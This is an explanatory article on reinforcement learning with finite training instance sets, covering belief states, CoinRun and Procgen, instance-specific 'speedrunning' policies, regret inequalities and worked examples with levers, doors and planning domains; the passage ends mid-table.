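# Generalising policies and instance-specific optimality in reinforcement learning on finite sets of instances

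## What does it mean to train a policy on a finite set of instances?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to earn reward in an environment such as a video game, a maze or a simulated robot's workshop. In many experiments, researchers train the agent on a limited set of fixed levels, say 500 levels of one game, and then test it on levels it has never met. An agent that plays the same 500 levels repeatedly can learn what lies ahead in each of them. The behaviour that earns the most reward with that knowledge may not be the best behaviour without it, so a higher training score does not always mean the agent is better at the game.

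### States, rewards and policies

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, describes the usual formal model. At each discrete time step $t$, the agent receives the environment's state $S_t$ and picks an action $A_t$. One step later it receives a numerical reward $R_{t+1}$ and a new state $S_{t+1}$. In one of the chapter's examples, a robot collects empty cans in an office. Its state is its battery charge, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the charge is low, recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery runs flat, somebody has to rescue the robot, and it gets a reward of $-3$.

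Many tasks break up into episodes, such as single plays of a game, after which the environment resets. The return is the total reward of an episode, often with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Discounting makes a reward count for less the later it arrives. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a single reward of 10 adds about 6.1 to the return from the start of the episode if it arrives on the 50th step, and about 3.7 if it arrives on the 100th. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the figures are 9.5 and 9.1, so reaching the reward sooner increases the return much less.

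A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return for an agent that starts in that state and follows the policy.

The model is a Markov decision process (MDP) if the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. The state must therefore contain everything about the past that affects the future, so the best policy can choose actions from the current state alone.

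### Hidden states and belief

Agents often see less than the full state. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) begins with the example of a robot finding its way around a large office building. Its sensors sometimes mistake a T-junction for an L-junction, and it may be almost sure that it is in the north-east corner of a floor without being sure which floor. The paper models such problems as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which is an MDP plus an observation function. This function gives the probability of each observation given the last action and the state it led to.

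A robot that reacted only to its latest observation would do the same thing in every corridor that looked the same. To do better, it must use its history of actions and observations. The history keeps growing, but the agent needs only the probability of each possible hidden state from it. These probabilities make up the belief. As Kaelbling and colleagues explain, an agent with a correct belief could not raise its expected reward by consulting any further detail of its past.

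They illustrate this with four squares in a row. The third square is the goal, and the other three look identical. The agent can go east or west; a move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and an agent that would run off the end stays put. Suppose that at first it is equally likely to be on square 1, 2 or 4. It goes east and does not see the goal. Its belief is now 0.10 for square 1 and 0.45 each for squares 2 and 4. It goes east again, still without seeing the goal, and the figures become 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The rule behind these numbers is

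$$b'(s') \propto O(o \mid s', a) \sum_s T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s),$$

where $b$ is the old belief, $T$ gives the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ after action $a$, and $O$ gives the probability of the observation $o$. The agent carries its old belief through the dynamics and then gives more weight to the states that fit what it has just seen. It may also act for the sake of information, for instance by stopping to read a sign, if what it learns is worth the delay.

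### CoinRun and Procgen

Much of the research on finite sets of levels uses CoinRun, a side-scrolling platform game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues designed for the purpose in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Between them are deadly saws, chasms, and enemies that pace back and forth. The episode ends when the character dies or collects the coin, or after 1,000 steps. The coin is the only source of reward, which later experimenters have usually set at 10. An optimal player needs between 50 and 500 steps, depending on the level.

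A program generates each level from a seed, a number that determines every choice the program makes, including the difficulty (from 1 to 3), the number of sections, their length and height, and how often obstacles appear. The same seed always produces the same level, and there are $2^{32}$ (about four billion) seeds. An experimenter can therefore train an agent on exactly 500 levels, drawing one at random for each episode, and then measure its score on other levels from the same generator without further training.

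CoinRun is partially observable. At each step the agent receives a 64 by 64 pixel colour image centred on its character, so it cannot see hazards further along the level. A single image also does not show the character's speed, which the agent needs to know to act optimally. Cobbe and colleagues therefore painted two small squares in a corner of the image to encode horizontal and vertical velocity. They could also have shown the agent several recent frames at once, or given it a recurrent network, a kind of neural network with memory.

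CoinRun later became the first of the 16 games in Procgen, a suite in which Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues applied the same principle to mazes, shooters and other platform games (*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). OpenAI's announcement, *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), says the suite was motivated by doubt about whether agents were learning a skill in older game benchmarks or roughly memorising particular routes.

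### What an instance is

*Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Bertran et al., 2020) formally defines a fixed training level, or instance, as a deterministic function. The function maps a sequence of actions to the sequence of states, observations and rewards that those actions produce.

An instance can be pictured as a tree of random outcomes. First, a starting state and a visual style, such as the background theme in CoinRun, are drawn at random. Then one reward, one next state and one observation are drawn for each action the agent could take. The same is done for each action that could follow each of those, and so on to the end of the episode. The root of the tree is the start of the episode, each branch is an action, and each node is the situation that one particular sequence of actions leads to. The version of CoinRun that Bertran and colleagues used has seven actions,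 so an episode of 50 steps allows $7^{50}$ action sequences, roughly $10^{42}$. An agent explores only a tiny fraction of the tree, but the whole tree exists, in principle, before the agent's first move and does not depend on how the agent plays.

All the randomness in the environment is therefore fixed when the instance is generated. An agent that repeats the same actions on the same instance gets the same result every time, down to the last pixel. In Chaser, a Procgen game modelled on Ms. Pac-Man, the level's seed determines the enemies' seemingly random decisions, so a player who repeats the same moves is chased in the same way each time.

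A smaller example, similar to one that Bertran and colleagues work through, is a gambling machine with two levers. On every pull, lever A pays 1 with probability 0.6 and lever B pays 1 with probability 0.4; otherwise they pay nothing. An episode is two pulls. Here are two possible instances of this environment in full.

| Pulls | Rewards in instance 1 | Rewards in instance 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
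| A, then B | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| B, then A | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| B, then B | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

In the environment, lever A is always the better choice, whatever has happened before. In instance 1, lever B pays on the first pull, and it pays again on the second if the first pull was also B. The machine has not changed between pulls. Each frozen outcome is attached to a node of the tree, so it depends on the whole sequence of actions so far, whereas in the environment the odds depend only on the current state.

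### Instances and contexts

Researchers also train agents on sets of instances that differ in their rules. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes such a set as a contextual MDP, a family of decision processes with one member for each "context". The context may be a seed, an identity number or a list of parameters. It stays constant through an episode and can alter the dynamics, rewards, starting states and observations; only the set of actions has to stay the same. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021), Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues also allow the dynamics and rewards to differ slightly between contexts. In *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025), the context sets physical quantities such as gravity or friction, while the reward function stays fixed.

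Instances in the sense of Bertran and colleagues share one set of rules. Two CoinRun levels have the same physics and the same reward for reaching the coin, and they differ only in the random choices the generator made. This affects what is worth learning. An agent that works out from its first few steps that the floor is slippery can use that knowledge on any slippery floor, including new ones, whereas working out that it is on training level 217 helps it only on that level.

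The two descriptions overlap. A Procgen level is a context, because its seed determines it, and it is also an instance. Any environment with random outcomes could be made contextual by treating the simulator's random seed as the context. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* does not do this automatically, because nobody controls the seed in the real world. That is reasonable for a robot on a factory floor, but the seeds are fixed for an agent that replays a stored set of levels, and the definition of an instance captures this.

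### Two values and three policies

A policy has a score on the training instances and a score on the environment as a whole. Write $G(\pi, i)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ on instance $i$; the only chance left in it comes from the policy's own random choices. For a set $I$ of $n$ instances, the two values are

$$V^I_\pi = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i \in I} G(\pi, i) \qquad \text{and} \qquad V_\pi = \mathbb{E}_i\,[\,G(\pi, i)\,],$$

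where the second is an average over fresh instances drawn from the environment. The difference $V^I_\pi - V_\pi$ is the generalisation gap. It is a poor measure by itself, because a policy that acts at random has a gap of about zero.

Bertran and colleagues show that a given policy's training score is an unbiased estimate of its true score, meaning that the training score averages out to the true one over many random draws of the instance set. This guarantee covers a policy chosen without reference to the set, but training chooses a policy because it scores well on the set, so the training score tends to overestimate the true one.

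Three policies matter for what follows. An instance-specific policy uses knowledge of one particular instance, and its score is its return on that instance. The training-set optimum is a policy with the highest possible $V^I_\pi$. The generalising policy is one with the highest possible $V_\pi$. On the gambling machine, with the two instances above as the training set, they come out like this:

| Policy | Instance 1 | Instance 2 | Average over the set | Expected on fresh instances |
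|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance-specific policy for instance 1: B, then B | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Training-set optimum: B, then B again if it paid, otherwise A | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.92 |
| Generalising policy: A, then A | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |

An agent that knew in advance which instance it was on could collect 2 every time. The training-set optimum is lower because the two instances look the same at the start, so the agent has to use its first pull to find out which one it is on. If the machine were painted red in instance 1 and blue in instance 2, the agent could tell them apart before its first pull and collect 2 on both. On a new machine, using the first pull to identify the instance hurts the agent, because the first payout carries no information about the second and the agent wastes pulls on the worse lever.

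Bertran and colleagues compare a speedrunner with a player who meets a game level for the first time. Speedrunners try to finish a game as fast as possible, and they know by heart every hazard in a level and the best sequence of button presses. The first-time player knows only the rules and plays cautiously, to reach the goal whatever the level contains. Suppose that a CoinRun level has a ledge whose landing place is off the screen. The speedrunner takes a running jump because she remembers that the ground beyond is clear. The first-time player edges forward until she can see where she will land. If that takes her ten more steps and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the speedrunner's discounted reward for the coin is about 10 per cent higher. On a new level, the speedrunner could get no reward because the same blind jump may end on a saw.

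A speedrunning policy recognises a training level and plays a memorised fast route through it. Bertran and colleagues prove that maximising training return can favour such a policy over a careful one that waits to see where it will land before jumping. How much the speedrunning policy gains depends on the game. If the landing place were always visible before a jump, memorising the level would save no time there, and both policies would jump at the same moment.

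## When can an instance-specific policy beat a generalising one?

A short inequality shows when a policy that knows the instance can do better than one that has to serve for every instance.

### The basic inequality

Suppose that instance $i$ comes up with probability $p_i$. On a training set of $n$ instances, each $p_i$ is $1/n$. Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies open to the agent, and let $G(\pi, i)$ again be the expected return of policy $\pi$ on instance $i$. Then, as long as best policies exist,

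$$\sum_i p_i \max_{\pi \in \Pi} G(\pi, i) \;\ge\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi} \sum_i p_i\, G(\pi, i).$$

The left side allows a different policy for each instance. On the right, one policy has to serve for all of them.

To prove it, let $\pi^*$ be a policy that achieves the maximum on the right. On any single instance, $\pi^*$ does no better than the best policy for that instance, so $G(\pi^*, i) \le \max_\pi G(\pi, i)$. Multiplying by $p_i$ and adding up over the instances gives the inequality. The difference between the two sides is

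$$\sum_i p_i \left[ \max_{\pi \in \Pi} G(\pi, i) - G(\pi^*, i) \right].$$

The bracket is the regret of $\pi^*$ on instance $i$, which is the best achievable return minus the return $\pi^*$ obtains. Regret is never negative, so the sum is zero only if $\pi^*$ has no regret on any instance with positive probability. Conversely, if some policy is optimal on all those instances, its average return equals the left side. The two sides are therefore equal exactly when one policy is optimal on every instance with positive probability.

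For the two-armed bandit, whose two instances looked the same at first, the left-hand side was 2 and the right-hand side was 1.5.

### Joining the best policies into one

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove that the two sides are equal whenever the policy can see which level it is in. In their model, a policy takes two inputs, the level $\theta$ and the state $s$. Its return on level $\theta$ depends only on what it does when the first input is $\theta$. So one can take a best policy $\pi_\theta$ for each level and define

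$$\pi^*(a \mid \theta, s) = \pi_\theta(a \mid \theta, s).$$

The joined policy combines the best policies for each level and follows the matching one on each level, so it has no regret on any level.

The joining step fails if the agent cannot see which level it is in. Suppose two levels look the same up to some moment, when the only optimal action is to go left in one and right in the other. The joined policy would have to do both in response to the same input, so the formula no longer defines a policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give the example of two levels with no optimal policy in common, where any policy has regret on at least one level. They use the term "irreducible regret" for the lowest average regret that any available policy can reach, which equals the gap between the two sides of the inequality.

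A hidden level does not always cause a gap. Two mazes may share their first ten corridors and differ only after a junction where a sign shows which maze it is. One policy can be optimal in both, because the agent learns which maze it is in before it needs to act differently, without losing any reward.

### Two doors

In a smaller example, a house has two doors, and a reward of 1 is equally likely to be behind either one. The agent can open a door immediately, or look first and receive a penalty of 0.1. There are two instances, one for each position of the reward.

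| Policy | Reward on the left | Reward on the right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the left door | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Open the right door | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Look, then open the correct door | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Best policy for each instance | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The best single policy is to look, and the gap is 0.1. More generally, suppose the reward is on the left with probability $q \ge 0.5$ and looking reduces the return by $c$. Guessing left earns $q$ on average and looking earns $1 - c$, so the gap is the smaller of $c$ and $1 - q$. With $q = 0.95$ and $c = 0.1$, guessing is better and the gap is 0.05. With $q = 1$ there is no gap, because guessing left never fails.

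Now suppose the wallpaper is green when the reward is on the left and blue when it is on the right. A single policy can use the colour to choose a side and collect a reward of 1 in both instances, so instance-specific policies no longer do better.

If every house follows the same colour code, going by the wallpaper is the generalising policy. But suppose the agent has trained on only two houses, which happened to have different wallpaper, and colour is unrelated to the reward in other houses. Going by the wallpaper still scores 1 in training, against 0.9 for looking, but in new houses it scores 0.5 while looking still scores 0.9. The training data are identical in the two cases. Bertran and colleagues give the background theme in CoinRun as an example of a cue like the wallpaper, because an agent can use it to recognise a training level.

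So equality on the training set does not mean the generalising policy does well there. Painting the two gambling machines different colours raises the training-set optimum from 1.5 to 2 but leaves the generalising policy at 1.

### The value of perfect information

Decision analysis calls the gap in the inequality the value of perfect information. It is the expected payoff of someone who learns the facts before choosing, minus the best expected payoff of someone who has to choose without them. Here the unknown fact is which instance the agent is in, and the options are whole policies. In the house with two doors, the value is 0.1, so a visitor should give up at most 0.1 of expected payoff to learn where the reward is.

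The information's value depends on what else the visitor can do. If she couldn't look, she could only guess, and the information would be worth 0.5. It is worth only 0.1 when she can learn the same thing by giving up 0.1 to look.

The value of information is never negative, since she can always ignore it, and a partial clue is never worth more than the full answer. If the wallpaper indicates the correct door 80 per cent of the time, following it earns 0.8, less than the 0.9 from looking, so the clue is worth nothing to her. A clue that is right 95 per cent of the time is worth 0.05.

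An agent that replays its training instances gets this information from earlier episodes, but the value of perfect information limits how much the agent can gain from it. Averaging a fixed generalising policy's regret over many random draws of the training set gives, by the definition of regret, the value of perfect information for the whole environment, however many instances each set contains. The training-set optimum therefore cannot beat the generalising policy by more than this value on average. In the house with two doors, memorising can add at most 0.1 per episode to the return from looking.

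### Hidden facts and frozen chance

The reward in the house is already behind one of the doors when the agent arrives, and an agent in a new house can find it by looking. Knowledge of an instance can also include how chance events will turn out, which an agent can't discover by looking.

Bertran and colleagues isolate this source of the gap with a gambling machine that has only one state, which the agent sees. Lever 0 pays 1 with probability $\bar{p}$, and every other lever pays 1 with a lower probability $\underline{p}$. The best policy in the environment always pulls lever 0 and earns $\bar{p}$ per pull. In a frozen instance with $m$ levers, the chance that at least one lever pays at a given point of the tree of action sequences is

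$$1 - (1 - \bar{p})(1 - \underline{p})^{m-1}.$$

A policy that knows the instance can pull a paying lever whenever there is one, so its expected reward per pull is at least the probability that some lever pays. If one lever pays with probability 0.6 and each of the others independently pays with probability 0.4, that probability is 0.76 for two levers and 0.996 for ten, while the generalising policy earns 0.6 per pull in both cases.

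The memorised pulls earn much less on a new machine. With ten levers, most of those that happened to pay in the old instance were among the nine worse ones. If the agent chose at random among the paying levers, the same pulls earn an average of about 0.43 each on a new machine. As the number of levers grows, this average approaches 0.4, the lowest any policy can get.

The inequality holds whether or not we count the frozen payouts as part of a hidden state. The distinction matters on new instances, where an agent can give up some reward to find out what is behind a door but cannot find out a lever's payout before pulling it. Likewise, an agent that has memorised a level of Chaser can know which way an enemy will turn before anything on the screen shows it.

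### Policies beyond the agent's means

A gap can appear even if the agent sees everything and nothing is random. The proof of the inequality works for any set of policies $\Pi$, as long as both sides use the same set. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use this to model a hidden level by excluding every policy that acts differently in situations that look the same to the agent. A limit on a network's size or computing time also excludes policies, and there may be a gap if the joined policy is one of them.

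Some clear cases come from automated planning, the branch of AI that works out sequences of actions from a symbolic description of a problem. A planning domain fixes the available actions and the relations that can hold between objects. An instance lists the objects, their starting arrangement and the goal. A policy is general if it solves every instance of a domain. In the cases below, the outcome of every action is certain and the policy has access to the whole state.

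In *Learning General Optimal Policies with Graph Neural Networks*, Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2021) chose 11 tasks for which shortest plans are easy to compute. For each task they trained a graph neural network, which can process any number of objects, to estimate how many steps remain to the goal. The policy moves to whichever next state has the lowest estimate. On 306 test problems, most of them with more objects than the training problems, the policies always reached the goal, and in 300 cases they did so by a shortest plan. On ten of the 11 tasks, a single policy matched the best plan for every test instance.

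The six exceptions were all in Rovers, a task where each vehicle has its own map. To find the nearest vehicle, a policy must use facts of the form "vehicle $r$ can drive from $x$ to $y$", which relate three objects, but the network can compute only properties that a logic with two variables can express. To check this explanation, Ståhlberg and colleagues built a simpler task in which robot vacuum cleaners have to clean one spot. The policy found a shortest plan in all 20 problems when the robots shared a map, but in only one of 20 when each robot had its own. The policy saw the full state in both versions, so hidden information cannot explain the difference.

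Computing time can also prevent a general policy from being optimal. In Blocksworld, where the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks, one general policy puts every block on the table and then builds the required towers from the bottom up. Suppose A is on B, B is on C and D is on the table, and the goal is a single tower with D on A, A on B and B on C. This policy takes ten actions, counting each pick-up and each put-down, when two are enough. A better policy would leave A, B and C in place, but finding a shortest plan in Blocksworld is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no policy that runs in polynomial time can be optimal on every instance. An optimal policy still exists, for instance one that searches through all possible plans, but it is too slow to use on large instances.

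Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2022), in *Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs*, compared a training objective that demands optimality with one that does not, training networks on problems with 4 to 7 blocks. The first objective required the estimated distance to the goal to be exactly one more than the lowest estimate among the next states, which only the true shortest distances satisfy. The second required it to be at least one more, which is enough to lead the agent to the goal by some route. On 20 problems with 9 to 17 blocks, the policy trained with the exact rule solved none, and the policy trained with the looser rule solved all 20. Its plans were close to optimal, totalling 440 actions against 422 on the 13 problems for which a conventional planner found a shortest plan.

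The exact rule does not always fail when shortest plans are NP-hard to find. They are NP-hard to find in Miconic, a task about a lift and its passengers, yet the policy trained with the exact rule solved all 120 test problems there, as long as it avoided states it had already visited. In Blocksworld itself, Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2025), in *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods*, aimed for shortest plans with a different learning method. They trained a network to choose the next state directly, with a penalty of 1 per step. One version solved all 23 test problems and matched the shortest plan on all 16 for which the planner found one. If P ≠ NP, every fast policy fails to find a shortest plan on some instances of an NP-hard task, but the test problems may not include those instances.

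Requiring the shortest plans did more harm in Logistics, where lorries and aeroplanes deliver packages. The same method at first solved only 8 of 22 problems, partly because the network could not determine whether a package in a vehicle was already in the right city. When Ståhlberg and colleagues added that fact to the state, the policy solved 91 per cent of the problems, with plans about 4.5 times as long as necessary. They then also changed the objective from the number of steps to the probability of reaching the goal without looping. The resulting policy solved every problem, with plans only 11 per cent longer than the shortest ones.

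### Beaten or tied

No instance-specific policy can beat a generalising one if the agent has sufficient resources, it sees the full state, and the same action in the same state has the same outcome probabilities in every instance. Frozen payouts break the last condition, because a lever's payout then depends on the whole sequence of earlier pulls.

Under these conditions the environment is an MDP, so some policy is optimal from every state. That policy is optimal on every instance, wherever the instance starts, so the two sides of the inequality are equal. Every generalising policy therefore has zero regret on every instance that has positive probability, including those in the training set.

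In one of their environments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues have a mouse look for cheese in a 13 by 13 maze. The agent sees the walls, the mouse and the cheese, and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese. If the shortest path takes $d$ steps, the best possible return is $\gamma^{d-1}$. A policy that always takes a shortest path gets this return in every maze, so an agent that has memorised a particular maze cannot do better.

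An instance-specific policy can still equal a generalising one in training return. A policy that stores one shortest route for each training maze, and wanders at random in any other maze, has the same training return as a policy that finds a shortest route in every maze. If the cheese is always in the top-left corner during training, the same is true of a policy that heads for that corner wherever the cheese is.

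Ghosh and colleagues produced such a tie by comparing three agents on pictures of clothing. The agent has to name the item in a picture and keeps guessing until it is right, with a penalty of 1 for each wrong guess. The first agent, trained with a standard algorithm called DQN, gives the same answer to a picture every time. The second guesses at random after a first mistake, and the third tries the remaining labels in order of confidence. All three performed equally well in training. On new pictures the DQN agent did worse than the other two, because after a wrong first answer it repeated the mistake until the episode ended.

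A cautious policy can be beaten even when no policy can beat the generalising one. Ghosh and colleagues imagine a robot zookeeper looking for the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can peek through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95 per cent of the time in any zoo, or follow a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where the otters are. In the training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map correctly, so following the map beats peeking. In new zoos, peeking is better if the robot misreads more than 5 per cent of the maps. A policy that reads all maps correctly would be unbeatable in both places, but many policies read the training maps correctly and misread others, and they earn the same training return as it does.

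## Why does maximising training return favour instance-specific behaviour?

On a fixed set of levels, an agent's past gives it information about its future that the same past would not give on a new level. A policy that uses this information can score higher in training than one that ignores it. Bertran and colleagues develop the argument in four lemmas, which cover the dynamics of a finite instance set, the training score as an estimate, the policy that maximises that score, and the size of the generalisation gap.

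### How a finite set changes the dynamics

In the environment, the probability of each outcome depends only on the current state and action, while in a single instance, the agent's actions so far determine every outcome. A set of instances falls between the two. The agent does not know at first which instance it is on, so it cannot be sure what will happen next, but its history rules out some instances.

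Let $H_t$ be the history up to step $t$. On an instance set $I$, the probability of reward $r$ and next state $s$ after action $a_t$ is

$$T^I(r, s \mid H_t, a_t) = \sum_{i \in I} p(i \mid H_t, I)\; T^i(r, s \mid H_t, a_t).$$

Here $p(i \mid H_t, I)$ is the probability that the agent is on instance $i$, given its history. $T^i$ is 1 for the one outcome that instance $i$ contains at this point and 0 for all others.

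Suppose the agent first pulls B on the machine with two levers. B always gives a reward on instance 1 and never does on instance 2, so the agent can infer from the first pull which instance it is on and whether pulling B again will give a reward. The state is the same in both cases, but the next reward from B differs, so the Markov property no longer holds.

Lemma 1 is that the true dynamics return on average:

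$$\mathbb{E}_{I \mid H_t}\left[\,T^I(r, s \mid H_t, a_t)\,\right] = T(r, s \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The average covers all the instance sets that could have produced the history. B gives another reward in some of those sets, and overall it does so 40 per cent of the time.

However, an agent trains on only one set, which resembles the environment only where many instances share the agent's history. Out of 500 two-lever machines, about 39 would pay on each of the first five pulls of lever A, and only about three on each of the first ten. Three machines are too few to estimate lever A's odds well. A set can therefore be large enough for the agent to learn the right odds early in an episode but far too small for it to learn them for later moves.

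If the agent could see the true state, its designers could make it act on the state alone. Under partial observability, the agent needs its history to work out the hidden state, and the same history can identify the instance. In an example from Bertran and colleagues, only one training level has two enemies before the first platform. An agent that remembers the enemies it has passed can recognise that level even if its background is plain grey.

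### The best score is too high

Lemma 2 is the guarantee, described earlier, that a given policy's training score is an unbiased estimate of its true score. When Bertran and colleagues submitted their paper to NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, a reviewer asked whether the policy has to be independent of the instances used to evaluate it. The reviewer pointed to a step in the proof that moves the policy's action probabilities outside an average over instance sets, which is valid only if the policy is the same for every set. In their published reply, Bertran and colleagues confirmed that the lemma needs this condition.

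A trained policy's training score tends to overestimate its true value, because training selects the policy for its high score. Suppose that training picks the highest scorer out of 100 policies, which all have a true value of 5 and training scores that scatter around 5. Each policy's score is an unbiased estimate of its true value, but the highest of the 100 scores will almost certainly be above 5.

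The same problem arises in planning under uncertainty. A freight company may have to position its lorries before it knows the day's orders. There are too many possible days to consider them all, so planners can draw $n$ days at random and find the plan that does best on those. This method is called sample average approximation. Mak, Morton and Wood (1999), in *Monte Carlo Bounding Techniques for Determining Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs*, proved that the best plan for the sample looks better on average than any plan really is. They wrote about minimising costs. For returns, the inequality is

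$$\mathbb{E}_I\left[\max_\pi V^I_\pi\right] \;\ge\; \max_\pi V_\pi.$$

The training-set optimum scores at least as high as the generalising policy on every training set. The generalising policy does not depend on the set, so its average training score across sets equals its true value, by Lemma 2. The training-set optimum's average training score is therefore at least that value. Mak and colleagues attribute the excess to "inside information" about the sample.

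They also proved that the excess never grows, on average, as the sample gets larger. Leaving out each of $n + 1$ instances in turn gives $n + 1$ smaller sets, and a policy's score on the full set is the average of its scores on the smaller ones. The full set needs one policy for all its instances, whereas each smaller set can have its own best policy. By the basic inequality of the previous section, the best score on the full set is therefore at most the average of the best scores on the smaller sets. The average excess is at its maximum with a training set of one instance, where it equals the value of perfect information.

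*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) links this bias to overfitting and to the "Optimizer's Curse", the tendency of an option chosen for its high estimated value to disappoint. In *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe the same pattern in agents trained on a few environments with different dynamics. Average return on randomly drawn training environments estimates general performance, but maximising it typically produces an overfitted policy. Usaratniwart and colleagues therefore choose between reward functions using a second set of environments, on which the agent never trains. Choosing the best result on the second set makes that score optimistic too, so a fair final test needs a third set, which they also use.

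### Two inequalities

Lemma 3 compares two kinds of belief that an agent could form from its history. The first, $b$, gives the probability of each hidden state. The second, $b^I$, gives the probability of each training instance and of each position in its tree of outcomes. Let $\pi^I$ be the best policy for the training set among those that act on $b^I$. The lemma consists of two inequalities:

$$V^I_{\pi^I} \;\ge\; \max_{\pi \text{ using } b} V^I_\pi \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_{\pi \text{ using } b} V_\pi \;\ge\; V_{\pi^I}.$$

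A policy that acts on a belief about instances does at least as well on the training set as one that acts on a belief about states, but at most as well in the environment as a whole.

The proof compares sets of policies. On the training set, $b^I$ keeps everything in the history that helps to predict what comes next, so $\pi^I$ is as good as any policy that uses the full history. Those policies include all the ones that use only $b$, so none of these can beat $\pi^I$ on the training set. On fresh instances, $b$ keeps everything relevant, so the best policy that uses only $b$ does at least as well as $\pi^I$.

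For the machine with two levers, the inequalities are $1.5 \ge 1$ and $1.2 \ge 0.92$. The machine has only one state, so a policy that acts on the state alone must choose between the levers in the same way at every pull. The best such policies score 1 on the two training instances. One always pulls A and another always pulls B, but always pulling B scores only 0.8 on fresh machines. An agent that cannot identify instances can therefore still overfit, because two instances are too few to show which lever is better.

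In their reply to a second reviewer, Bertran and colleagues agreed that Lemma 3 of their paper shows only that suboptimal behaviour can happen. Both inequalities in the lemma are "greater than or equal to", and they can both be equalities in a maze where the agent can see everything, so Bertran and colleagues call the policies "potentially sub-optimal" in the lemma. In the paper's discussion, however, they write that they have shown the optimal policy for a finite instance set to be a speedrunning one, which is a stronger claim than the lemma proves.

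Together with the result on selection, the lemma splits the average generalisation gap of $\pi^I$ into two parts. With $\pi^*$ as the generalising policy,

$$\mathbb{E}_I\left[V^I_{\pi^I} - V_{\pi^I}\right] = \Big(\mathbb{E}_I\left[V^I_{\pi^I}\right] - V_{\pi^*}\Big) + \Big(V_{\pi^*} - \mathbb{E}_I\left[V_{\pi^I}\right]\Big).$$

The first bracket is the optimism of the training score, and the second is the return that the agent loses on new instances. Neither can be negative. Two agents with the same gap can therefore lose different amounts of return on new instances.

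### A machine with ten levers

In the gambling machine example of Bertran and colleagues, an instance-specific policy can gain a lot on its own instance and lose a lot on a new one, compared with a generalising policy. With ten levers, one paying with probability 0.6 and nine with probability 0.4, the instance-specific policy earns about 0.996 per pull on its own instance and about 0.43 on a new machine, while the generalising policy earns 0.6.

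To derive the 0.43, suppose that the instance-specific policy picks at random among the levers that pay. When the best lever pays, it competes with $K$ of the other nine levers, and the policy picks it with probability $1/(1+K)$. The average of this fraction is

$$\frac{1 - 0.6^{10}}{10 \times 0.4} \approx 0.248.$$

The policy therefore pulls the best lever about $0.6 \times 0.248 \approx 0.149$ of the time and one of the worse levers about 0.851 of the time. On a fresh machine it earns

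$$0.149 \times 0.6 + 0.851 \times 0.4 \approx 0.43$$

per pull. Its training score is 0.40 above that of the generalising policy, and its score on fresh machines is 0.17 below.

The figure of 0.43 depends on how the policy chooses between levers that all pay. A policy that chooses the best lever whenever it pays earns 0.52 on fresh machines, while one that avoids the best lever whenever another one pays earns 0.40. All three policies have the same training return, so maximising training return doesn't favour any of them over the others.

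An agent that trains on many identical-looking machines must find out which one it is on before it can use what it has memorised about that machine. Each pull has two possible outcomes, so the agent needs at least nine pulls to tell 500 machines apart. It therefore has little chance to use what it has memorised in an episode of three pulls, but can use it for most of an episode of 100 pulls.

### Wallpaper that means nothing

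In the house with two doors, the agent earns 1 for opening the correct door and loses 0.1 if it looks first. Suppose now that the wallpaper is unrelated to the reward's position and the training set contains $m$ houses with each wallpaper. The agent can see the wallpaper, so it can choose a different action for each wallpaper.

Take a single wallpaper. The reward is on the same side in all $m$ houses with probability $2 \times (1/2)^m = 2^{1-m}$. In that case, the agent gets the full reward of 1 in all of them by opening that door without looking. Otherwise, the best guess is correct in at most $m - 1$ of the $m$ houses. For $m$ up to 10, it earns no more than 0.9 on average, so looking is at least as good. (At $m = 10$, a nine-to-one split makes guessing and looking equally good; assume that the agent looks.)

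The training-set optimum therefore guesses on a fraction $2^{1-m}$ of the wallpapers, on average, and looks on the rest. Its expected training return is

$$2^{1-m} \times 1 + (1 - 2^{1-m}) \times 0.9 = 0.9 + 0.1 \times 2^{1-m}.$$

In fresh houses with the same wallpapers, its guesses are correct only half the time, so it earns

$$2^{1-m} \times 0.5 + (1 - 2^{1-m}) \times 0.9 = 0.9 - 0.4 \times 2^{1-m}.$$

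| Training houses per wallpaper ($m$) | Share of wallpapers on which it guesses | Training return | Return in fresh houses | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 1 in 2 | 0.950 | 0.700 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 1 in 16 | 0.906 | 0.875 | 0.031 |

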